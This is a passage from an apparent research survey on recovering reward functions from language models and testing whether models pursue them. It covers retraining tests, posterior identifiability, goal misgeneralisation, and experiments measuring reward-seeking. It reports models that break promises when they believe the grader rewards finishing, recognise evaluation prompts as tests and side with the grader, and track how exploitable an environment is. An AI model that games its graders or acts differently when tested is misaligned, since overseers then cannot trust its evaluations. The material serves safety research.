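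Retraining on the same prompts is an even weaker test of the reward on other prompts. Suppose two rewards give the same score to every answer to a provocative prompt but opposite scores to medical advice. If all the retraining prompts are provocative, both rewards produce the same updates and final model. Testing that model on medical questions shows how the baseline's behaviour generalises, but not which reward scores medical advice correctly.

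Some of the improvement may not come from the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of faulty reward signals, describes a case where random rewards improved a model by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct ones, though other models didn't benefit in this way. In another case, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths benchmark with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that two checkpoints of the same model had different outcomes after learning from identical answers with identical random rewards. A retraining test therefore needs a comparison run with a random reward.

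Retraining is also a poor way to distinguish between rewards of different quality. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on their benchmark led to similar results after RLHF. Results got worse when the reward model and the language model came from different families. Retraining a different base model is therefore a harder test, but a failure might only reflect a mismatch between the reward model and the new base model.

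### The first-round reward and its failure

In *The Alignment Auditor*, retraining with the rewards from rounds two to five reduced toxicity about as much as retraining with the original classifier. The average reward and KL divergence also followed similar paths during training. This is good evidence that the recovered reward can detoxify this baseline on this kind of prompt. But because the test used the same baseline and similar prompts, it doesn't support the much broader conclusion by Bou and colleagues that they have recovered a faithful representation of the model's "true alignment objective".

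Retraining the Llama model with the reward from the first round led to reward hacking. The model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And", and it strayed from the prompt's topic. A count of toxic words would not have shown the worst of these failures, so a report on retraining should include samples of the text.

Bou and colleagues attribute the failure to a posterior that was still too wide, but retraining used only the posterior's average, so the width could not have affected the model directly. The average did change between rounds, and by round two it reflected twice as many pairs. A simpler explanation is that the first-round reward was less accurate, especially on odd text that neither model had written. Fitting all the pairs in a single round and retraining on the result would help decide between these explanations.

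*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a similar problem in ordinary RLHF. As the language model changes, it writes text unlike the reward model's training data, so the reward model becomes less accurate. The paper refits the reward model, giving more weight to existing examples that resemble the language model's current output. This led to better summaries and chat answers without new data.

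The length of the retraining run also matters, because a reward that passes a short test may fail a longer one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested repaired rewards on new agents in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. The agents did nearly as well as possible in all three. But performance on the glucose task got worse when training ran for much longer than it had during the repair.

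### New kinds of prompts and a control reward

Held-out prompts from the same collection test whether the reward memorised its data. Testing whether it describes the trained model more generally requires a different kind of prompt. For a detoxified model, these might include ordinary requests for help, history questions that quote slurs, and prompts in another language. The analyst samples both models on these prompts, measures how often the reward picks out the trained model's output, and again compares the result with the log-ratio's accuracy.

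*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) shows why this matters. In a simple grid, an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching and covering a goal block. A network trained to predict this reward also gave a high score when the goal had been destroyed, presumably because the goal disappears from view either way. The learned reward would work well in the original grid, but in a new grid with an object that destroys the goal, it would lead the agent to that object, and the agent would earn a true reward of zero.

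A control reward shows how much of the result depends on the trained model. The analyst takes both outputs in each pair from the baseline, uses toxicity labels to decide which one is preferred, and fits a reward with the same features and number of pairs as the recovered reward. This control can't contain information about the RLHF training. If it classifies toxic text as well as the recovered reward does, good classification is not evidence that the method recovered anything from the trained model.

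In *The Alignment Auditor*, moving from the 1B to the 8B Llama model raised the chance that a non-toxic text outscores a toxic one from 83% to 92%, but accuracy at recognising the trained model's output rose by only two percentage points. Bou and colleagues interpret the improvement as more faithful recovery. It could also come from the larger model's better representation of toxicity, which it would have had without any RLHF.

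A second control is to swap the two outputs in a random half of the pairs before fitting. The reward should then be right about half the time on new, unswapped pairs. A much higher score would point to a leak in the data or the evaluation.

### Does a narrower posterior mean less ambiguity?

The central claim in *The Alignment Auditor* is that successive rounds of data reduce non-identifiability, and its main evidence is a falling log-determinant. But the log-determinant can keep falling while the most important question about the reward remains unanswered.

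Suppose a reward has two features, politeness and length, which always change together in the data. Whenever the trained model's output is one unit more polite than the baseline's, it is also one unit longer. Both weights have a prior variance of 1. With $\alpha = 1$, each pair adds $p(1-p)$ to every entry of the posterior's *precision matrix* (the inverse of its covariance matrix), where $p$ is the predicted probability of preferring the trained model's output. If $p$ is close to one half, this is about a quarter, so 100 pairs give

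$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + 25\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}26&25\\25&26\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{with inverse} \quad \frac{1}{51}\begin{pmatrix}26&-25\\-25&26\end{pmatrix}.$$

The inverse contains the true variances. An approximation that treats the weights as independent, fitted as Bou and colleagues fit theirs, instead gives each weight a variance of $1/26$. That would be correct only if the other weight were already known.

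| Quantity | Before the data | True posterior | Independent approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of each weight | 1 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Variance of their sum | 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Variance of their difference | 2 | 2 | 0.08 |
| Log-determinant | 0 | −3.9 | −6.5 |

The data determine the sum of the weights quite precisely but provide no information about their difference. The auditor therefore knows no more than before about whether training rewarded politeness, length or both. A million more pairs of the same kind would lower the log-determinant further without changing this. The approximation also hides the problem, because it assigns the difference about as little uncertainty as the sum. This error then becomes part of the prior for the next round.

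The numbers in a language model's internal representation are often correlated, so the same thing can happen with thousands of features. Different data would help. Ten pairs in which politeness rises while length falls would cut the variance of the difference from 2 to 0.33. An auditor can look for such pairs by choosing prompts that call for short, polite answers.

A shrinking posterior isn't even good evidence that there is a reward to find. The amount a pair adds to the precision, $p(1-p)$, is largest when the reward scores the trained model's output and the other output equally. If someone assigned the preferences by tossing a coin, the posterior would settle around weights of zero and shrink at least as fast as with real preferences. Conflicting pairs therefore tend to narrow the posterior in this model, whereas Bou and colleagues expect them to widen it.

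For the 1B Llama model on the toxicity task, the log-determinant was −196 after one round and −897 after all five, while accuracy on pairs was nearly the same (76.0% and 75.2%). By Bayes' rule, splitting the data into rounds does not change the true posterior. The difference in log-determinant must therefore come from using more data, from the approximation, or from the additional fitting, since each round ran for 3,000 steps.

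The log-determinant is also a sum over all the weights, so it is hard to compare between models of different sizes. Bou and colleagues cite a fall from −897 for the 1B model to −1,285 for the 8B model as evidence that larger models have more identifiable rewards. But these models' internal representations have 2,048 and 4,096 numbers. With one weight for each number, the averages are −0.44 and −0.31 per weight. If the prior variance was 1 in both cases, a typical weight has a variance of about 0.65 in the smaller model and 0.73 in the larger one, so the larger model's weights are slightly less certain.

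Even a correct posterior leaves out uncertainty about the assumptions behind it. The reward may not be linear, $\alpha$ may be wrong, and the trained model's output may not always have been the better one.

### When uncertainty only measures distance

The posterior should also warn an auditor about texts whose scores are unreliable. As evidence that it does, Bou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data. A linear model would produce a correlation like this almost automatically. With independent weights, the variance of the reward is

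$$\mathrm{Var}[R(o)] = \sum_j \sigma_j^2\,\phi_j(o)^2,$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of weight $j$. The features have a mean of zero on the training data, so $\phi_j(o)$ is the text's distance from the training average along feature $j$. If the weights have similar variances, the sum is roughly a constant times the squared distance. A distance and its square are strongly correlated over a moderate range. For distances of 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 0.99.

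The same relationship holds before the method has seen any preferences, because all the weights then have the same prior variance. The high correlation is therefore not evidence that the method learned where its reward is reliable. In the example with politeness and length, the reward's variance under the true posterior is 0.04 for a text one unit above average on both, and 2 for a text one unit above average on politeness and one below on length. Both texts are equally far from the average, but the data support a score for only the first. Under the independent approximation, both have a variance of 0.08.

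The variance can still be useful for finding unusual text. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, a text from a prompt with keywords had a higher variance than a text from one without them about 87% of the time. The toxicity classifier's score separated the two only 56% to 58% of the time, and the average recovered reward 63% to 71%. But plain distance from the training average would probably do about as well, and it doesn't require a reward.

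An auditor can better check a particular conclusion by refitting the reward on different random samples of the pairs, or by using an approximation that keeps the correlations between weights. If some plausible rewards imply that training favoured politeness and others imply that it favoured length, the auditor should report that the question is open.

### What a report should state

A report of a recovered reward should give enough detail for a reader to judge it without repeating the work:

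- the trained model, the reference checkpoint, the prompts, the sampling settings, and any sorting or labelling of the outputs;
- the behavioural assumption, the value of $\beta$ if known, and whether the reward applies to tokens or complete answers;
- accuracy on held-out pairs, with the best achievable accuracy and the result after random swapping;
- the distance from the training reward, if it is known, after subtracting each prompt's average, and the texts used to measure it;
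- the starting model, prompts and length of any retraining run, with samples of its text and the result of training on a random reward;
- results on kinds of prompts that were not used in the fit;
- the results of a control reward fitted without the trained model;
- which conclusions hold across all the plausible rewards, and which features the data can't separate;
- whether the claim is about the training reward, a reward that explains the behaviour, or what the model pursues.

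## Whether the recovered reward is what the model pursues

A reward can pass every test in the previous section without settling whether the model pursues it. Suppose an auditor recovers a reward that predicts a chatbot's answers on new kinds of prompts, every other reward that fits well agrees with it, and retraining on it produces a chatbot that behaves like the original. The auditor has found the chatbot's goal if having a goal just means behaving as the goal would predict. But if it means that something in the network represents the goal and guides the output, the auditor still has to look for that inside the network.

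### Goals as good predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), that whether a system has goals depends on whether attributing goals to it predicts its behaviour. Someone facing a chess program could try to predict its next move from the voltages in its circuits or from its source code, but it is far easier to assume that the program wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a sensible move. Dennett called this strategy the *intentional stance*. He held that any system whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in detail really does have beliefs and desires, and that there is no further fact about whether the system has them.

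A recovered reward fits this picture well, because it corresponds to the desires and the behavioural assumption corresponds to the rationality. A reward of 1 for doing whatever the model does is no use here, because stating it takes as long as stating the whole policy.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device from its behaviour alone. The paper describes a device by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises.

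In a simplified example, an object makes 20 moves through a grid of 100 cells, winding around walls to reach one of them. Under the agent description, the goal is equally likely to be any of the 100 cells and each move has a probability of 90%, to allow for slips, so the whole path has a probability of $0.01 \times 0.9^{20} \approx 0.0012$. If the object is instead a device with a separate, unknown rule for every cell, each move has a probability of one in four, and the whole path has a probability of about $10^{-12}$. If the two descriptions start at even odds, the path makes the agent description more than a billion times as likely as the other.

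If all 20 moves had been to the right, a much simpler device could have produced them by always moving in the same direction. There are only four directions, so the probability of the moves under this device is $0.25 \times 0.9^{20} \approx 0.03$, and the device is favoured by 25 to 1. Whether the system counts as an agent therefore depends on which devices and goals the analyst considers, which is why Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative.

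MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use the maximum causal entropy assumption for a similar purpose. They take a candidate reward, find the temperature at which it best predicts the observed behaviour, and measure how much better it predicts than random guessing. In a choice between two options, a system scores $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ if it always takes the better one, 0.19 if it does so 80% of the time, and 0 if it chooses at random. The analyst has to restrict the candidate rewards beforehand, because any deterministic policy would get the maximum score under a reward for exactly the actions it takes.

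A low score may only mean that the system is bad at the task. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) therefore estimate a model's abilities from subtasks, then measure how fully it uses them when given a goal. They found that goal-directedness, measured this way, differs from task performance and is fairly consistent across tasks. Most of the models they tested did not fully use their abilities.

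All three measures favour descriptions that predict well, and predicting well is a good reason to use a description. But none of the measures distinguishes a network that represents a goal from one that produces the same behaviour in some other way. Dennett would reply that there is nothing left to distinguish, but an auditor has practical reasons to care about the mechanism, because two networks that behave identically today may behave differently after further training or in a new situation.

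### What reward does during training

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) attacks the assumption that a model trained on a reward comes to want it. The argument starts from how training works. In the simplest policy-gradient method, an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ changes the network's weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,A\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y|x),$$

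where $\eta$ is the step size and $A$ is the *advantage*, here the answer's reward minus the average reward. The reward only determines the direction and size of the update. In general, the network doesn't receive it as an input, and once training is over nothing needs to compute it. What remains is a network in which the computations that led to well-scored answers have become stronger.

*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) describes one of Turner's examples, in which a computation makes a robot pick up rubbish whenever its rubbish detector fires near the centre of its visual field. Rewarding tidiness strengthens this computation, so the robot becomes tidier without representing the reward or even the idea of a tidy room.

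This shows that a model need not pursue its training reward, but doesn't rule out that it could. A language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning and can represent the process that scores it. If it infers what the grader rewards and answers accordingly, and the answer scores well, the update also strengthens that reasoning. Experiments are needed to find out which computations training strengthens most.

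A model's score can't show whether it pursues the recovered reward, because reward functions generally don't depend on what happens inside the model. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses this to argue that the reasoning behind a rewarded behaviour may depend on where training started. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that pursuing reward is only one of a family of motivations that training would favour equally. For example, a model might aim for a high score, or to be the version its developers deploy. As long as high scores lead to deployment, it would give the same answers with either aim, so IRL would recover the same reward.

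### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

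Suppose IRL is applied to runs from the training levels, with a reward of $w_c$ for touching the coin plus $w_e$ for reaching the right-hand end. Every successful run earns both, so the runs can only determine the sum of the two weights, as with politeness and length in the previous section. If the sum is 10, a reward of 10 for the coin alone and a reward of 10 for the end alone predict the same behaviour. Both would pass a test on new levels of the same kind, and training a new agent on either would produce the same updates.

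Changing the level can separate the weight on the coin, $w_c$, from the weight on reaching the end of the level, $w_e$. Suppose the path forks into two equally long branches, one leading to the coin and the other to the end of the level, and the agent takes the second branch 80% of the time. Under Boltzmann choice with a temperature of 1, $w_e$ exceeds $w_c$ by $\log 4 \approx 1.4$. No amount of observation on the original levels could have revealed this difference.

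The recovered reward now differs from the training reward, which was for the coin alone. An auditor who read the developers' code and assumed that the agent pursued the coin would have predicted its behaviour less well than one who watched the agent in the changed levels. We would expect this from Turner's argument.

Even so, "reach the end" may not be what the agent pursues. A simple habit of moving right and jumping at obstacles would produce much the same runs. A level in which the route to the end first leads left might help distinguish the two, because an agent with the habit would get stuck against a wall, while one that planned a route to the end would turn back. But an agent that pursued the end of the level might also get stuck if it had never learned to handle such levels.

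Langosco and colleagues also found that moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common. That fix is easy for someone who already suspects that the coin's position matters, but an auditor of a chatbot has to guess which of the many things that occurred together in training might later occur separately.

### Known goals and unknown beliefs

Knowing the right reward may not be enough to predict behaviour in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an agent whose choices depend on an internal model of the world. They derive bounds on how well even an ideal observer could predict those choices in an environment where nobody has seen the agent act.

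The following example illustrates this kind of limit. An agent that wants money can press button A, which pays out 60% of the time, or button B, which pays out 50% of the time. A lamp in the next room is on 95% of the time. The agent can't see the lamp when choosing, but may have learned how the lamp affects the payouts. The agent always presses A. The observer knows that the agent's beliefs about the overall rates are correct, but doesn't know what the agent believes about the lamp.

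If someone tells the agent that the lamp will stay on, it must think that, with the lamp on, A pays out at least $(0.60-0.05)/0.95 \approx 58\%$ of the time and B at most $0.50/0.95 \approx 53\%$, so the observer can be sure that it will press A. If someone tells the agent that the lamp will stay off, its beliefs about either button's payout rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so its past behaviour gives the observer no basis for a prediction, even though the observer still knows its goal perfectly.

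Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that differences between an agent's model of the world and the real world limit what its behaviour can reveal about its goals. Standard IRL assumes that the agent knows its environment. If it doesn't, the method will attribute behaviour caused by a false belief to an odd desire. In the example, an agent that wrongly believes B yields more when the lamp is off will press B, and the observer may conclude that it likes B.

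The bounds apply only to inference from behavioural data, so an experimenter who can change the agent's beliefs or read them from its network may do better.

### Changing what a model expects to be rewarded

Like the coin and the end of the level, what the developers intend and what the grader rewards usually coincide when a language model is trained. Højmark and colleagues separate the two in an experiment on OpenAI's o3 by changing what the model believes. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In their most striking result, described in earlier sections, a late checkpoint broke a promise far more often after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task.

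The researchers trained test models to please a known party, but their first design, which taught each model about only one party's preferences, didn't work. Each model's behaviour shifted by roughly the same amount whichever party the documents described. The models' written reasoning showed why. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favours list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python), concluded that the leadership must agree with European law, and started using list comprehensions.

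The final design, which the promise experiment also used, therefore sets the grader against another party and swaps their preferences between two copies of the model. Suppose a feature appears in a share $p_1$ of the programs from the copy that believes the grader prefers it, and in a share $p_2$ from the copy that believes the other party does. The measure is then

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

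A positive value means the model agrees with the grader. For the broken promises, the formula gives about 4.2 for the late checkpoint and 0.75 for the earlier one.

The main tests used three coding style choices with no correct answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotes, and how to handle errors. Each set of beliefs took about 4,600 invented documents per party. The documents described what the parties reward but never how models respond, because a model might otherwise have imitated the models in the documents.

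The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose during training. The gaps between pairs of other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed comparatively flat. This makes it less likely that the tendency rose just because later checkpoints are more easily swayed by documents.

Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy favoured the party it had been trained to please. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports tests on two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. The grader's average advantage on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 percentage points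 in one model, and much less in the other, where Redwood thought the reward hacking was weaker.

From o3's ordinary programs, passive IRL might have recovered a small reward for comprehensions. That reward would have described the programs accurately, but passive IRL could not have shown that it would reverse if the model came to believe that the grader preferred loops.

Asking a model what it pursues, or describing the grader in the prompt, can give misleading results. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised such a prompt as a test and sided with the user because they thought graders would reward it. A model that seeks reward could therefore appear to care about users.

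The results come from a run without safety training and apply mostly to coding. The models didn't always recall the invented beliefs during a task, so a gap near zero could mean either that a model ignores the grader or that the documents had little effect. The rise also may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, and did not find the effect.

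### When training favours reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) studies why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, which bears on why some training runs might produce reward-seeking and others not. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures behind these changes so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

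A rough calculation shows why variety could matter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple rule for how a behaviour grows in a common form of reinforcement learning. If a share $p$ of the model's answers show the behaviour, and these have an average advantage of $\bar A$, then each batch of training adds

$$\kappa\eta \cdot p \cdot \bar A$$

to the behaviour's log-weight, where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training recipe. Common behaviours therefore get more reinforcement than rare ones that score equally well. The developers found that they could predict how behaviours would change more accurately by combining their starting frequency with their advantage under the reward than by looking at the starting frequency alone.

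Suppose a model has two equally effective ways to solve each task. In half its answers, it uses a trick that works only on that task. In 1% of its answers, whatever the task, it reasons about what the grader wants. With one task, the trick gets 50 times as much reinforcement as reasoning about the grader. With 100 tasks and the same total number of batches, each trick gets a hundredth of the training, but reasoning about the grader is reinforced in every batch and so gets twice as much reinforcement as any single trick.

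The break-even point is 50 tasks, or 500 if reasoning about the grader starts at 0.1% instead of 1%. This only describes the start of training, because the shares soon change, but the fuller model in *Physics of RL* has a similar pattern. The rarer reward-seeking is initially, the more varied training has to be for it to dominate, and the boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

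The calculation works for any general strategy, including doing what the user asked for. Varied training alone therefore gives reward-seeking an advantage over narrow tricks but not over honest helpfulness. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over helpfulness only where the grader mistakenly rewards answers that a helpful model wouldn't give. Developers who want varied training without this side effect would need to find and correct the grader's mistakes.

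IRL can't test this hypothesis from a finished model's behaviour. It could show that some behaviour became more common across a series of checkpoints, but either a collection of separate tricks or one general strategy might produce that increase. Testing the hypothesis requires control over training, or at least an experiment like Højmark and colleagues' at several points during training.

### Looking for the goal inside the network

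Arghal and colleagues examined the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, while it steered an agent towards a target square in small grids with walls. It moved the agent one step at a time, with the whole grid in view. It did worse in larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. From its behaviour alone, the model looks like a somewhat unreliable agent whose goal is to reach the target square.

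The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The key was useless once they removed the door, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. IRL would account for this by assigning keys a small reward. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, which may be closer to a habit than a desire, though the agent's moves don't show which it is.

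Arghal and colleagues trained small networks, called *probes*, to read the contents of each grid cell from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a blurred map of the grid. Even in the largest grids, their estimates of the agent's and the goal's positions were off by less than two cells on average. About 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were correct on the blurred map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of direction towards the goal. Without the map, an observer would have had to attribute these failures to the reward or to random error.

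That 58% is hard to interpret without a chance baseline. In an open grid, two of the four directions often bring the agent closer to the goal, so some mistakes would count as correct moves even on an unrelated map. The figure was highest in fairly open grids (88%) and lowest in mazes (37%), as expected if chance explained part of it. The model's moves also agreed with the real grid slightly more often than with the single most likely decoded map.

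Other probes partly decoded the model's plans. Just before the model gave its first move, they identified that move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the model began to reason, they identified the first move 42% of the time and predicted the first five moves in order 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing all five. Finding a plan in the network is evidence of a goal that the moves alone can't provide, because a model could also produce those moves by reflex, without planning.

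But a network can contain information that doesn't affect what it does. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or goal was elsewhere. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and changing a single layer had no effect at the positions they tested. They leave the causal link between the map and the behaviour open.

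Okcu, Wang and colleagues combined probes with IRL on the same model in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026). They fitted a value for each state to 3,194 of the model's decisions, assuming that it tends to move to the most valuable neighbouring cell. They then measured how much less valuable each move was than the best move given the decoded beliefs. The average shortfall was 0.47 when they forced the model to choose immediately and 0.27 after it had reasoned.

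The probes found the agent's exact position less often after reasoning (13% of the time, down from 35%), so the improvement didn't come from a more accurate internal map. In three examples, the model correctly stated that a wall blocked its way and then moved into the wall anyway. IRL alone would have to treat such a move as noise or infer a reward for hitting walls, but the model's statement suggests that it had the right information and didn't use it to choose the move.

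Okcu and colleagues' fitted values give only weak support for any stronger claim. On new states, the values predicted only 45% of the model's moves after reasoning and 29% before it, barely better than guessing. Some of the measured gap between beliefs and actions may therefore come from errors in the recovered values. Okcu and colleagues say that their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

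When the researchers inserted reasoning that the model had written for a different decision, its choice followed the inserted text. Editing the model's internal activity during reasoning gave them only limited control. For this model, at least, the written reasoning seems to determine the action more directly than any representation they could find and edit.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5, described by Højmark and colleagues, give more direct evidence that a model uses an internal representation. Probes showed that the model tracked how easily it could exploit an environment for reward, and that both this tracking and its unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When the researchers suppressed the representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The model was therefore using that representation to earn reward. Fitting a reward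 to its outputs could not have established this. To tell whether the model was pursuing the grader's approval or only using its representation of the grader to complete the task, researchers would need a further experiment in which the two goals require different behaviour.
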